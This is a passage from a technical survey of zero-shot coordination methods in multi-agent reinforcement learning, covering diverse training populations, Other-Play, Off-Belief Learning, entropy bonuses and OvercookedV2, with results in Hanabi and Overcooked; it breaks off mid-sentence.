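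Including the checkpoints in the training population more than doubled the best response's score with a model of human play in Overcooked, from 4.7 to 10.6 soups per episode. Varying the partners' network architecture raised the score to 7.0 when the population contained only fully trained agents, but brought no gain when it also contained the checkpoints. These results show the value of partners with different skills. They are weaker evidence about conventions, because 32 seeds may produce many copies of one convention and few or none of another.

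Other methods reward differences directly. In Maximum Entropy Population-based training, which Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced, partners earn a bonus for actions that are rare in the population. If π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies, an action a in state s earns

task reward − α log π̄(a|s)

where α sets the size of the bonus. This encourages a high entropy of π̄, meaning that the population as a whole spreads its choices widely. Two drivers who both keep left have an entropy of 0, while a left-keeper and a right-keeper have an entropy of log 2, the maximum for two actions. But two drivers who each toss a coin also have an entropy of log 2, although neither follows a convention. Zhao and colleagues saw some of both effects in Overcooked. Their partners' routines became more varied but also less predictable, and one cook threw an onion to a random spot.

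They also had the new agent train more often with partners it scored poorly with. An agent that trains equally often with every partner can raise its average score by doing very well with the easy ones and neglecting the rest.

### Partners trained to be incompatible

Partners can act differently and still follow the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two pairs of cooks who divide the work the same way but walk different routes. A measure based on actions counts the pairs as different, yet a cook from one pair could work well with a cook from the other.

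An alternative is to reward partners for scoring well in self-play and badly in cross-play. Suppose one driver has already learned to keep left. A second driver who also keeps left scores 1 in self-play and 1 in cross-play with the first, a difference of 0. If the second driver keeps right instead, it scores 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, a difference of 1. The second driver therefore learns to keep right, even if ordinary self-play would nearly always have produced another driver who keeps left.

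LIPO, one of the first methods of this kind, trains the whole population at once. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that this can make training unstable. CoMeDi, by Sarkar and colleagues, adds one convention at a time and keeps the earlier ones frozen.

Both kinds of training can produce partners that only appear to follow different conventions. An agent can learn an arbitrary opening move, such as putting a plate in an odd place, which Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. It then cooperates if its partner gives the expected response and deliberately fails otherwise. Its self-play score stays high and its cross-play score falls, even though it may do the task the same way as other agents.

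CoMeDi discourages them by starting some training episodes with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves. At a random moment, without notice, the episode becomes ordinary self-play and the agent is rewarded for a high score. An agent that sabotages the game after an unfamiliar opening now loses reward. In full, a new policy π maximises

J(π, π) − αJ(π, π*) + βJₘ(π, π*)

where π* is the earlier convention most compatible with π, Jₘ is the score after a mixed opening, and α and β are weights.

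Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in a game where two players on a short line score by landing on the same spot. With β = 0, a player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games, which ended the game with a heavy penalty. With β = 0.5, players no longer stepped off the line, and they reached the maximum self-play score. With β = 1, the new agent was too cooperative, and 24% of its cross-play games followed the same course as the first convention.

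ADVERSITY, another method from 2023, addresses sabotage in Hanabi by using the game's hidden cards. It reinterprets what an agent has observed as part of a plausible self-play game, so the agent can't tell from its observations that its partner is unfamiliar. This doesn't work in games such as Overcooked, where both players see everything.

Rewarding incompatibility can still leave out a convention that matters. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which agents must meet at one of four corners. LIPO's objective, which weights incompatibility by α, gives a value of 36 − 48α to a complete population with one policy for each corner. It gives 40 − 40α to a population with two policies for each of two corners and none for the others, so the incomplete population scores higher for every positive α.

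### Partners written by a language model

In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) define variety through descriptions of how people might play. They ask a language model for many styles of play, such as a cook who specialises in putting onions in pots, and have it keep the best. The model then writes each style as a Python program. A second model checks recordings of the program against the description, and the first revises the code until the two match or the attempts run out.

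They trained a best response to these programs and tested it with scripted partners that were not used in training. In all four tasks, it had a higher average score than agents trained with self-play partners, Fictitious Co-Play, the entropy bonus or CoMeDi. The results with each agent's worst partner were more mixed. In a task where two agents must meet at one of four landmarks, the best response scored 1.41 and CoMeDi 1.40. In Overcooked, the best response scored 31.2 and CoMeDi 11.2, but the best response's standard deviation over five runs was 44.6, so its training was unreliable.

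The choice of test may also have helped PopGen, because the scripted partners were programs with clearly defined roles, which makes them more like PopGen's training partners than like agents trained in self-play. But Teiletche and colleagues wrote the scripts without language models and kept them out of the prompts, so PopGen's training partners were not copies of the test partners.

### Giving rare conventions equal weight

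A population may contain every convention but some only rarely. Sriraman and colleagues showed this with a matching game that had four equally valuable conventions. Two allowed only one action each, one allowed two interchangeable actions and one allowed six. A learner whose partner chooses randomly among the ten actions is six times as likely to match by playing one of the six as by playing an action that matches only itself. Most self-play runs therefore settled on the largest convention, and an agent trained as a best response to those agents got little practice with the other conventions.

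Their solution is to group the agents by convention using the cross-play matrix, choose a convention at random, and then choose an agent that follows it. If 90 agents keep left and 10 keep right, a learner normally meets a right-keeper one time in ten, but with rebalanced sampling this rises to half the time.

Rebalancing raised scores by up to 40% when test partners were spread evenly over the four conventions. It helped even when the researchers specified the wrong number of conventions, though it helped most with the right number. But it cannot add a convention that no training run has found. It also relies on future partners being equally likely to follow each convention, as the test partners were. If nine in ten real partners keep left, training equally with partners who keep left and partners who keep right may prepare an agent less well than training with the original population.

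### Partners that can follow several conventions

The partners discussed so far each follow one convention, but real partners may adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with all adaptive partners in repeated games, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. For example, one partner might cooperate only with agents that play A from the first round, and another only with agents that play B from the first round. Whatever an agent plays first, it permanently loses the chance to cooperate with at least one of them. An agent therefore needs some assumption about how its partners adapt.

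Agents trained only with fixed partners learn to follow their partner's choice, which can lower their score with partners who would switch. Suppose a partner opens with B in the 20-round game, where matching on A earns 2 points and matching on B earns 1. An agent that plays B throughout earns 20 points. If it instead plays A for three rounds, it earns 34 points if the partner then switches to A, and 17 if the partner doesn't and the agent switches to B. Playing A first gives a higher expected score if the chance that the partner will switch is above 3/17, or about 18%. In a population of fixed partners that chance is zero, so the agent never learns to try A when its partner opens with B.

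ConventionPlay, the method of Sriraman and colleagues, adds partners that can switch between some conventions but not all. It has three steps:

1. Train agents in self-play from different seeds and group them into conventions using their cross-play matrix. Each of these fixed-convention agents expects its partner to do things its way.
2. Train a set of adaptive agents. For each one, choose at least two conventions but not all of them, and train it as a best response to fixed-convention agents from that subset.
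3. Train the final agent as a best response to the fixed-convention and adaptive agents together.

The final agent doesn't know which kind of partner it has or which conventions that partner can follow. The objective doesn't reward influence for its own sake, but to score well, the agent must try a valuable convention, see whether the partner follows, and defer to the partner if it doesn't.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method on an eight-action version of the matching game, a rendezvous at one of six landmarks, and Task-Relay, in which two agents build an object by one of five routes. In each task, the conventions all had the same value, only some differed in value, or all had different values. The test partners were agents with fixed conventions, adaptive agents trained on subsets of conventions, or hand-coded adaptive agents.

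The table gives average scores over five seeds, as a percentage of the task's range. The first number in each cell is for ConventionPlay with spectral clustering, and the second for the best of seven baselines in that cell. Many partners cannot follow the most valuable convention, so even a perfect agent would score below 100 in some cells.

| Task and values of conventions | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-coded adaptive partners |
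|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, equal | 94.4 / 95.6 | 85.5 / 72.0 | 93.0 / 94.1 |
| Matching, partly different | 41.2 / 41.8 | 50.5 / 47.1 | 29.5 / 27.8 |
| Matching, all different | 36.6 / 37.4 | 52.6 / 48.1 | 17.2 / 15.9 |
| Rendezvous, equal | 91.1 / 97.5 | 93.5 / 94.4 | 64.9 / 68.5 |
| Rendezvous, partly different | 65.8 / 66.0 | 72.6 / 62.9 | 39.3 / 32.7 |
| Rendezvous, all different | 60.6 / 56.5 | 66.1 / 53.7 | 36.6 / 27.9 |
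| Task-Relay, equal | 83.1 / 90.0 | 83.2 / 82.7 | 70.8 / 76.9 |
| Task-Relay, partly different | 74.3 / 81.3 | 75.1 / 53.8 | 68.7 / 40.2 |
| Task-Relay, all different | 44.7 / 44.3 | 53.7 / 14.5 | 58.6 / 24.8 |

When conventions were equally valuable, there was no better one to steer towards, so ConventionPlay matched the best baseline or fell slightly behind, except in the matching game with trained adaptive partners. When values differed, it scored 1 to 39 points above the best baseline with every type of adaptive partner. The largest gains were in Task-Relay, where agents trained to follow could get stuck waiting for each other to commit.

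Trying other conventions takes time when partners are fixed. When a partner kept to the least valuable action in the matching game, ConventionPlay took three to six rounds to adopt that action. Sriraman and colleagues put the resulting loss at up to 5% when values differ, although the best baseline was 7 points ahead in one version of Task-Relay. Grouping agents by matrix factorisation instead of clustering lowered the score with trained adaptive partners in the last row from 53.7 to 32.4, and the score varied widely between seeds.

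### Nested training

Biswas and colleagues based a similar method, NestRL, on how people reason about one another. They used a version of Overcooked in which two players must settle on one of three salads without talking, and each must add an ingredient. Level-0 agents are hand-designed and always make the same salad. Level-1 agents train against subsets of them and learn to adapt. The final level-2 agent trains against the level-1 agents, so it practises only with partners that adapt, unlike ConventionPlay's final agent. At each stage, the agents from the level below stay frozen.

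Freezing the training partners is meant to stop agents from developing private codes together. For comparison, Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents simultaneously, and these succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners but only 18.75% with unseen ones. Some pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same salad, so they disagreed about more than the recipe. For six designs trained by the nested method, success fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points with unseen partners. But those partners were the same kind of adaptive agent, trained from new random seeds, and were probably easier to work with than agents from another co-trained pair.

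A theorem in the paper shows that, under certain assumptions, nested training cannot produce a private code, defined as an arbitrary protocol that fails with every partner who doesn't use it. If level-0 agents use no code, an agent that coordinates perfectly with them cannot depend on one either, and the same argument applies at each higher level. The result follows almost directly from the definition. It assumes that a single policy can coordinate perfectly with every agent on the level below and that training finds that policy, which real training achieves only approximately.

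The level-2 agent succeeded in 82% of episodes with unseen adaptive partners when every partner could make every salad. The same network trained only with fixed partners succeeded in 63%. Five other designs also did better with nested training, and one of them reached 92%, so the gain came largely from the training partners. When partners could make only some of the salads, NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes and the other designs in 28% to 41%. The other designs had their original training in this second comparison, so it doesn't separate the effect of the training partners from that of the network.

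The agents' behaviour reflected the partners they had trained with. Level-1 agents learned to wait, and committed to a salad after their fixed partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent, trained with partners that wait, committed first in 79.6% of episodes. When it didn't know what its partner could make, it often picked up one ingredient and watched the response. If its partner couldn't use that ingredient, it switched to a suitable salad 61% of the time, but only 21% of the episodes in which it switched succeeded.

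Twenty-five people then played with NestRL and with PACE, the strongest baseline, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. The pairs delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. The success rate also rose over successive episodes with the same person for NestRL but stayed flat for PACE.

### Opponents with conflicting interests

VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Google researchers had produced cooperation by training agents against a varied pool of opponents. The underlying paper, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), studies the prisoner's dilemma played over many rounds. Each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

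Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against simple opponents. Each simple opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Episodes lasted 100 rounds, and agents had to work out what kind of opponent they faced from how it played. Under these conditions, the agents learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple opponents or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect.

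The researchers traced the cooperation to a sequence of effects. Agents that face varied opponents learn to adapt within an episode, which lets a second agent learn to exploit them by drawing them into cooperating while it takes more than its share. When two agents that have learned to do this meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The researchers tested each stage separately and found the expected behaviour. The experiments used small networks that learned to predict sequences of play, although VentureBeat describes the method as training a large language model agent.

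Cooperation under conflicting interests is a different problem from choosing a convention. Two drivers both want to avoid a collision and need only know which side the other will take. A player in the prisoner's dilemma may know exactly what the other will do and still gain by defecting. Mutual pressure can give such a player a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't help two willing partners choose among equally good conventions. The experiment does support the earlier point that agents learn to read their partners when their training gives them a reason to.

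### Which population resembles real partners?

All these methods depend on a guess about future partners. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well their agent will do with a person, but the bound holds only if some member of the training population has a policy close to that person's. Nobody can check this without human data. A larger and more varied population is more likely to include such a member, but it may also include a lot of behaviour that no real partner would show.

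The choice of test partners can reverse the ranking of methods. In the rendezvous task of Teiletche and colleagues, CoMeDi scored 1.40 with its worst partner and Fictitious Co-Play scored 0. In the rendezvous task of Sriraman and colleagues, with equally valuable landmarks and fixed partners, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 89.4 and the better of two versions of CoMeDi averaged 80.2. The studies differ in the number of landmarks, how they built the populations, and whether they report the score with the worst partner or the average score. Neither result shows which method would do better with people.

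In a study by Sarkar and colleagues, 25 people played in one Overcooked kitchen with an agent trained on all eight conventions that CoMeDi had found for that kitchen. The researchers used a classifier to estimate which convention each person's games most resembled. Twenty people mostly followed the first convention, three the eighth and two the third. Three of the eight conventions hardly appeared. Weighting the conventions equally would have described this group poorly.

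The extra conventions were still useful. Ordinary self-play had found the first convention, yet an agent trained only in self-play scored 2.08 with these people, while the agent trained on all eight scored 3.68. None of the people kept to a single convention throughout. These results suggest that varied partners also help an agent cope with departures from the usual convention, although the two agents differed in their training objective as well as their partners.

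Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, tested how closely a population of training partners resembled people. In their game, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. They built partners with human-like reaction delays and limited perception, then compared the partners' solo play with that of 20 people on 22 measures, such as how long a player held each control. The constrained partners were at a distance of 4.12 from the people, compared with 7.41 for ordinary agents and 1.19 between two random halves of the human group. The constrained partners were more realistic overall but still clearly distinguishable from people, and ordinary agents were closer on five measures.

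Simmons and colleagues then tested how much each trained agent depended on how its partners had been made. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored 47.6 points lower with partners made by other methods than with new partners made by their own. Agents from a population that had trained against one another scored 34.9 points lower. Agents trained with the constrained partners scored 63.1 points higher, but mainly because their own kind of partner was the hardest for all the agents. When tested with the same unfamiliar partners, they did about as well as the other two groups. Training with more realistic partners had not raised scores with artificial partners, and a planned study with 100 people will test whether it helps with human partners.

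Tests with people answer the objection most directly, and they can show that something other than the partners matters. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play Overcooked in two kitchens with agents trained by six methods. The agent that scored highest had trained with varied partners in many kitchens, but never in either test kitchen. It beat agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play, the entropy bonus, CoMeDi and PACE, all of which had trained in the test kitchens. It also beat an agent trained in many kitchens by self-play alone, so varied partners still helped when the environment varied too.

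## Training methods that avoid arbitrary conventions

Training with varied partners prepares an agent for several conventions. Another approach is to keep agents from learning arbitrary conventions, so that agents trained separately have compatible policies.

### Agreeing on a learning rule

In zero-shot coordination, developers can agree on a learning rule but cannot train their agents together. For example, several firms might build self-driving cars that will meet on the road. Hu and colleagues asked which rule such developers should choose. Self-play is a poor choice because each firm's cars may learn a different convention.

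Their answer, Other-Play, relies on symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. Write φ for the relabelling, s for a state, a for the players' actions and s′ for the next state. The probabilities P of moving between states and the rewards R must then satisfy

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a), φ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′)

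and a similar condition holds for observations. For example, if a robot must reach the centre of a square room, mirroring the room and swapping the moves "left" and "right" changes nothing that matters. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so each of their 120 possible orderings gives a symmetry. The ranks are not, because players must play the cards of each colour in ascending order.

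A relabelling also turns one policy into another. If π keeps left and φ swaps left and right, then φ(π) keeps right. Self-play maximises J(π, π), whereas Other-Play maximises

the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ

The agent's partner follows the same policy but with randomly shuffled labels, so the agent cannot rely on a label meaning the same thing to both of them.

In the lever game from the first section, matching on any of nine levers pays 1 and matching on the tenth pays 0.9. Any reordering of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. An agent that always pulls a particular one of the nine therefore averages only 1/9, or 0.11, under Other-Play, because its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of them. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, because its payoff is unique, so an agent that always pulls it scores 0.9 with every relabelled partner. An agent that pulls the tenth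 lever with probability q has an Other-Play score of

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

which is highest at q = 1. The tenth lever would still be the best choice at any payoff above 1/9. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with Other-Play in separate runs all chose it and scored 0.9 together.

Other-Play cannot help when a game gives no basis for preferring one option. In the drivers' game, every policy has an Other-Play score of 1/2, whether it keeps to one side or tosses a coin. Other-Play helps when there is a safe alternative, as in a game from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). Put in terms of the two drivers, the game gives them 2 points if both keep left or both keep right, −2 if they collide, and 1 if either stops to let the other pass. A driver who always keeps left scores 2 in self-play but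 0 under Other-Play, because half the relabelled partners keep right. A driver who always stops scores 1 under both.

For larger games, the training program randomly relabels the game for each agent at the start of every episode. In Hanabi, one player might see red cards as blue while the other sees them as green, so the players cannot give hints about red a private meaning. Hu and colleagues added this form of Other-Play to a self-play method whose twelve agents had averaged 2.52 points when paired with one another. This cross-play average rose to 15.32, while self-play scores barely changed. When agents also learned to predict whether their cards were playable, the cross-play average was 22.07 with Other-Play and 17.65 without it.

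The agent that averaged 15.75 points with people from a board game club came from this last group. Its games ended early, with all lives lost, 45% of the time, compared with 85% for the self-play agent. For each of 20 decks, one person played with the Other-Play agent and another played with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks and tied on two.

### Conventions that survive relabelling

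Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. A Hanabi agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", since that convention treats all colours alike. Hu and colleagues found such an agent among those they trained with Other-Play.

Treutlein and colleagues give a smaller example. Two players each choose between two levers in each of two rounds, gaining 1 for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can then both repeat their choice or both switch levers. Neither plan depends on how the levers are labelled, and both are optimal under Other-Play, with an average score of 0.5. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average score is −0.5.

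The designer must also give Other-Play the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* removes this requirement by learning, from experience of the game alone, relabellings that preserve a policy's expected score. These form a broader class than the game's exact symmetries, and training with them gave better cross-play. The search covers only one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations, so agents can still learn some incompatible conventions.

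*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds known symmetries into the network, so that relabelling what the agent observes relabels its actions in the same way. It also reports that average cross-play scores varied greatly between groups of agents when details such as batch size or random seeds changed. Wolski and colleagues found no such effect across eleven program variants, all of which used Other-Play. But three of the eight agents in one variant were noticeably weak, and a smaller group containing those three would have made the variant look incompatible. Small groups may explain part of the variation reported in the 2022 paper.

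### Off-Belief Learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, control how agents interpret one another's actions. Their method does not need a list of symmetries. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference policy π₀, normally one that picks every legal action with equal probability.
2. At each turn, calculate how likely each hidden state is, given what the agent has observed, as if π₀ had chosen all past actions. These probabilities are the agent's belief.
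3. Train a new policy π₁ to choose the best action under this belief, assuming that everyone will follow π₁ from now on.
4. Use π₁ as the next reference policy and repeat, which gives level 2, level 3 and so on.

In step 3, the value of an action is the average, over hidden states drawn from the belief, of

the reward now + the later rewards if everyone follows π₁

For example, only 1s are playable at the start of a Hanabi game, and three of the ten green cards are 1s. If a player learns from a hint that one of its cards is green, the chance that this card is playable is 30%, ignoring the cards the player can see elsewhere. If the partners had privately agreed to hint only at playable cards, the chance would be 100%. But a random partner would hint at a green card just as often whether or not it was playable, so under π₀ the hint has only its literal meaning. At level 1, the receiver therefore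 learns to ignore secret signals, so the sender gains nothing by sending them.

Higher levels bring back some inference. Suppose a level-1 player would give this hint 60% of the time if the card is playable and 20% of the time if it isn't. A level-2 player that receives the hint then puts the chance that the card is playable at

(0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 56%

The hint now means more than "this card is green", but agents from separate training runs interpret it the same way because every run starts from the same reference policy.

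Hu and colleagues proved that a given reference policy π₀ leads to exactly one new policy, provided that agents choose actions with a fixed amount of randomness. The proof works backwards from the last turn. There, the belief depends only on π₀ and no later moves remain, so the action values are fixed. That fixes the values on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn.

This proof requires players to take turns. If they act at the same time in a one-step game, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and the method is the same as self-play. Designers can restore uniqueness by treating one player as moving first, without the other seeing the move. This doesn't help in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so pulling one of the nine equal levers is worth 0.1 and pulling the tenth is worth 0.09. The second player therefore picks one of the nine, and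 the two players match about one time in nine.

The method worked well in Hanabi. The table gives average scores for agents from five runs of each method. One test partner relied on colour hints, and the other had learned to imitate human players using records of online games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With colour-hinting agent | With imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
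| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The Other-Play agents had consistently learned to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card, which explains their low score with the colour-hinting agent. With Off-Belief Learning, level 1 agents score nearly 21 points out of 25 using only literal information. Higher-level agents gain about three more points by interpreting what partners do. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports that one measure of convention use rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Off-Belief Learning therefore produces conventions at higher levels, but separate runs mostly produce the same ones.

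The program first trains a belief model, a network that predicts the cards in a player's own hand, on games played by the reference policy. At each training step, it draws a possible hand from this model, sets up a fictitious game with that hand, and plays out the agent's action and the partner's reply. The agent learns from the rewards in the fictitious game. Setting up these games requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and every level adds another round of training. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor to train a single two-player agent through six levels.

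### Beliefs about unfamiliar play

A belief model may be unreliable in situations it has not seen. At level 1, it learns from random players, who soon lose with scores close to zero, but it must then predict hands in the new policy's long, successful games. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proposed two remedies.

The first trains the belief model on situations that the new policy reaches. The program draws a hand from the current belief model, lets the reference policy act from there, and uses the result to train the model's prediction for the next turn, so the model extends its beliefs one turn at a time. The program cannot train the model on the true hands from those games, because the model would then learn what actions mean when the new policy takes them, rather than what they would mean if the reference policy had taken them.

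Cui and colleagues tested this in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three and without the usual check that rejects impossible hands. The ordinary belief model produced possible hands on 83% of turns at level 1, compared with more than 99.5% for the new one. The cross-play score at level 1 rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

The second remedy trains the policy in games with other partners, such as agents from the levels just above and below. The policy learns only from its own turns and still interprets past actions as if the reference policy had taken them, so it gets used to unfamiliar situations without learning its partners' private signals. In standard Hanabi, the two remedies together raised the cross-play score at level 5 from 23.99 to 24.30. Agents trained on 3,200 games played by an imitator of human players also scored slightly higher when partnered with that imitator,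 averaging 16.64 points, up from 16.19. Cui and colleagues describe both procedures as approximations that may not reach the exact solution.

### Keeping choices random during training

Learners settle on an arbitrary convention because a small early lean towards one action grows. A bonus for randomness counteracts this. Many reinforcement learning programs add such a bonus, mainly to encourage exploration. It equals a coefficient α times the entropy of the agent's choices. In the drivers' game with payoffs of 1 and 0, a small lean grows if α is below 1/2, but shrinks if α is above 1/2, until both drivers choose each side with equal probability.

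Forkel and colleagues proved that a threshold of this kind exists in every finite cooperative game. Above it, training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and no symmetry of the game changes that policy. Agents from separate runs are therefore fully compatible. The proof assumes that agents store a separate set of action probabilities for every possible history and follow the exact direction of improvement, without the noise of real training. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy training, but Forkel and colleagues found an error in that part and now present it as a conjecture.

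A larger bonus for randomness can encourage agents to break a symmetry if it also counts randomness in later rounds. Suppose that drivers who pass freely enter a second round with ten meaningless actions, while all others finish. Those who pass freely can then get more of the bonus by choosing randomly in the second round, so the bonus rewards agreeing on a side.

High entropy lowers scores because agents keep making random moves. Forkel and colleagues correct for this after training by having each agent always take its most probable action. In two-player Hanabi with α = 0.01, agents averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With α = 0.05, they averaged 24.48 and 24.45, beating the 24.30 achieved by Cui and colleagues. With three players, the same increase in α raised cross-play from 3.57 to 24.28. An ordinary training method, with no list of symmetries or belief model, thus outperformed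 specialised ones. In Overcooked, cross-play sometimes kept improving up to α = 0.50, although earlier studies had used at most 0.1.

But in some games, enough entropy to make agents compatible also leads them to a poor policy. Forkel and colleagues describe a game with three actions, in which two players score 3 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and 0 otherwise. The best policy that treats the first two actions alike always chooses the third, for a score of 2. But high entropy makes each player's partner nearly random, so the first two actions each earn about 3 × 1/3 = 1, while the third earns about 2/3. Agents therefore choose the first two equally often and the third less often. After training, they split between the first two and average 1.5.

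For the same reason, this method would choose among the nine equal levers in the lever game. Like Off-Belief Learning, it evaluates each lever against a partner that chooses almost at random, so a lever that pays 1 looks slightly better than the tenth lever, which pays 0.9. Other-Play instead evaluates each lever against a relabelled copy of the agent, which pulls the tenth lever whenever the agent does. Forkel and colleagues found a similar failure in the Cat and Dog signalling game when an honest signal is expensive, because paying for it is worthwhile only if the partner responds reliably.

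### When partners must form a convention during play

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, questioned whether the original Overcooked tests conventions at all. They trained agents in self-play, but started episodes from situations that had arisen when different agents played together. The agents never trained with each other, so they could not develop shared conventions, yet in one kitchen their average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140. Much of the original gap between self-play and cross-play therefore came from agents meeting unfamiliar situations, not from incompatible conventions.

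In their new version of the game, cooks see only nearby squares, and only one of them may know the recipe. It has three kinds of kitchen, each in two layouts:

- In grounded coordination, a cook can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner.
- In test-time protocol formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct.
- In demo cook, there is neither a button nor feedback, and a cook must infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

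Ten agents were trained with each method. The first column of scores is for self-play agents paired with themselves, and the other columns are cross-play averages. Scores can be negative because agents lose points for wrong deliveries.

| Kitchen | Self-play score | Self-play agents | Varied starting situations | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
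| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the test-time kitchens, no fixed meaning for a signal can work with every partner, so the cooks must establish one as they play. Suppose there are two recipes, and one cook signals each by placing a different object on the counter. The other cook guesses what the first object means, then learns its meaning from whether the delivery succeeds, so all later deliveries can be correct. Over ten deliveries, the pair would average 9.5 correct, compared with five for a pair that ignored signals because they might be arbitrary.

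Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, describe existing methods as under-coordinating, because the resulting agents keep to fixed strategies and cannot form a convention with a new partner. The Other-Play results show more specifically that agents could not replace their private signals when a partner did not understand them. These agents scored 121 and 175 when paired with themselves in the two test-time kitchens, so they had developed signals that worked within a run. Other-Play shuffled only the recipe ingredients in this experiment, which may have left other private signals available.

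Other-Play's objective allows agents to learn to form conventions during play. In the two-round lever game, its best policies do this by guessing until they match and then building on the match. In practice, agents trained with Other-Play did not learn comparable behaviour in these kitchens. Off-Belief Learning has a more basic limitation, since its agents interpret past actions through a fixed reference policy, whatever the partner has done. Gessler and colleagues did not test it, but expected it to struggle in the test-time kitchens. Hu and colleagues had noted that people introduce conventions within a game and that their method does not.

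The Yokai Learning Environment, based on a cooperative memory game with face-down cards, exposes similar weaknesses. Chirra and colleagues reproduce baselines from its creators, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), for a nine-card version with perfect memory.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| The same with high entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
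| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in Yokai only by using so much entropy that the agents barely learned to play. When agents had imperfect memory, Other-Play scored 0 even in self-play, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 in a small comparison. These limits apply to the reinforcement learning methods, since coding agents that write their policies as programs have achieved higher cross-play scores on both benchmarks.

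### What avoiding conventions costs

People often benefit from arbitrary conventions. Chirra and colleagues point out that Hanabi players may agree beforehand on how to interpret hints, and that footballers in a casual game may agree on who will play in goal. An agent that avoids such agreements may miss out on reward it could have shared with willing partners.

How much agents lose by avoiding arbitrary conventions depends on the game. In Hanabi, agents that infer nothing beyond the literal content of hints score about three points lower, which is the difference between levels 1 and 4 of Off-Belief Learning. Avoiding only the conventions that differ between runs lowers the score by almost nothing, since agents trained with high entropy score 24.45 in cross-play and the best self-play score in the same study was 24.51. In the drivers' game, two strangers without a convention cannot expect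 to score more than 1/2. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a matrix game of this kind, in which success depends largely on both players forming the same arbitrary convention.

The cost also depends on the partners. Take the version of the drivers' game in which stopping always scores 1, and suppose that a share m of drivers keep left while the rest keep right. Keeping left then scores

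2m − 2(1 − m) = 4m − 2

on average, which is better than stopping if m is above 3/4. When nothing favours one side, m is 1/2 and stopping is the right choice. On a real road, where nearly everyone keeps to the same side, a driver who always stops gives up almost half the available score. The payoffs do not determine m, so a designer can estimate it only from evidence about how the partners actually drive.

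## How the training environment shapes conventions

Most of the agents described so far learned in a single environment, such as one Overcooked kitchen. Training in many environments can stop agents from memorising a routine that works in only one. The details of an environment, such as what agents can see and what earns them reward, can also determine which convention they reach.

### One partner, many environments

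Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, asked whether varied environments could replace varied partners. Write S(π, π, m) for the expected score when policy π plays with a copy of itself in environment m. Instead of averaging over partners in one environment, their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, maximises

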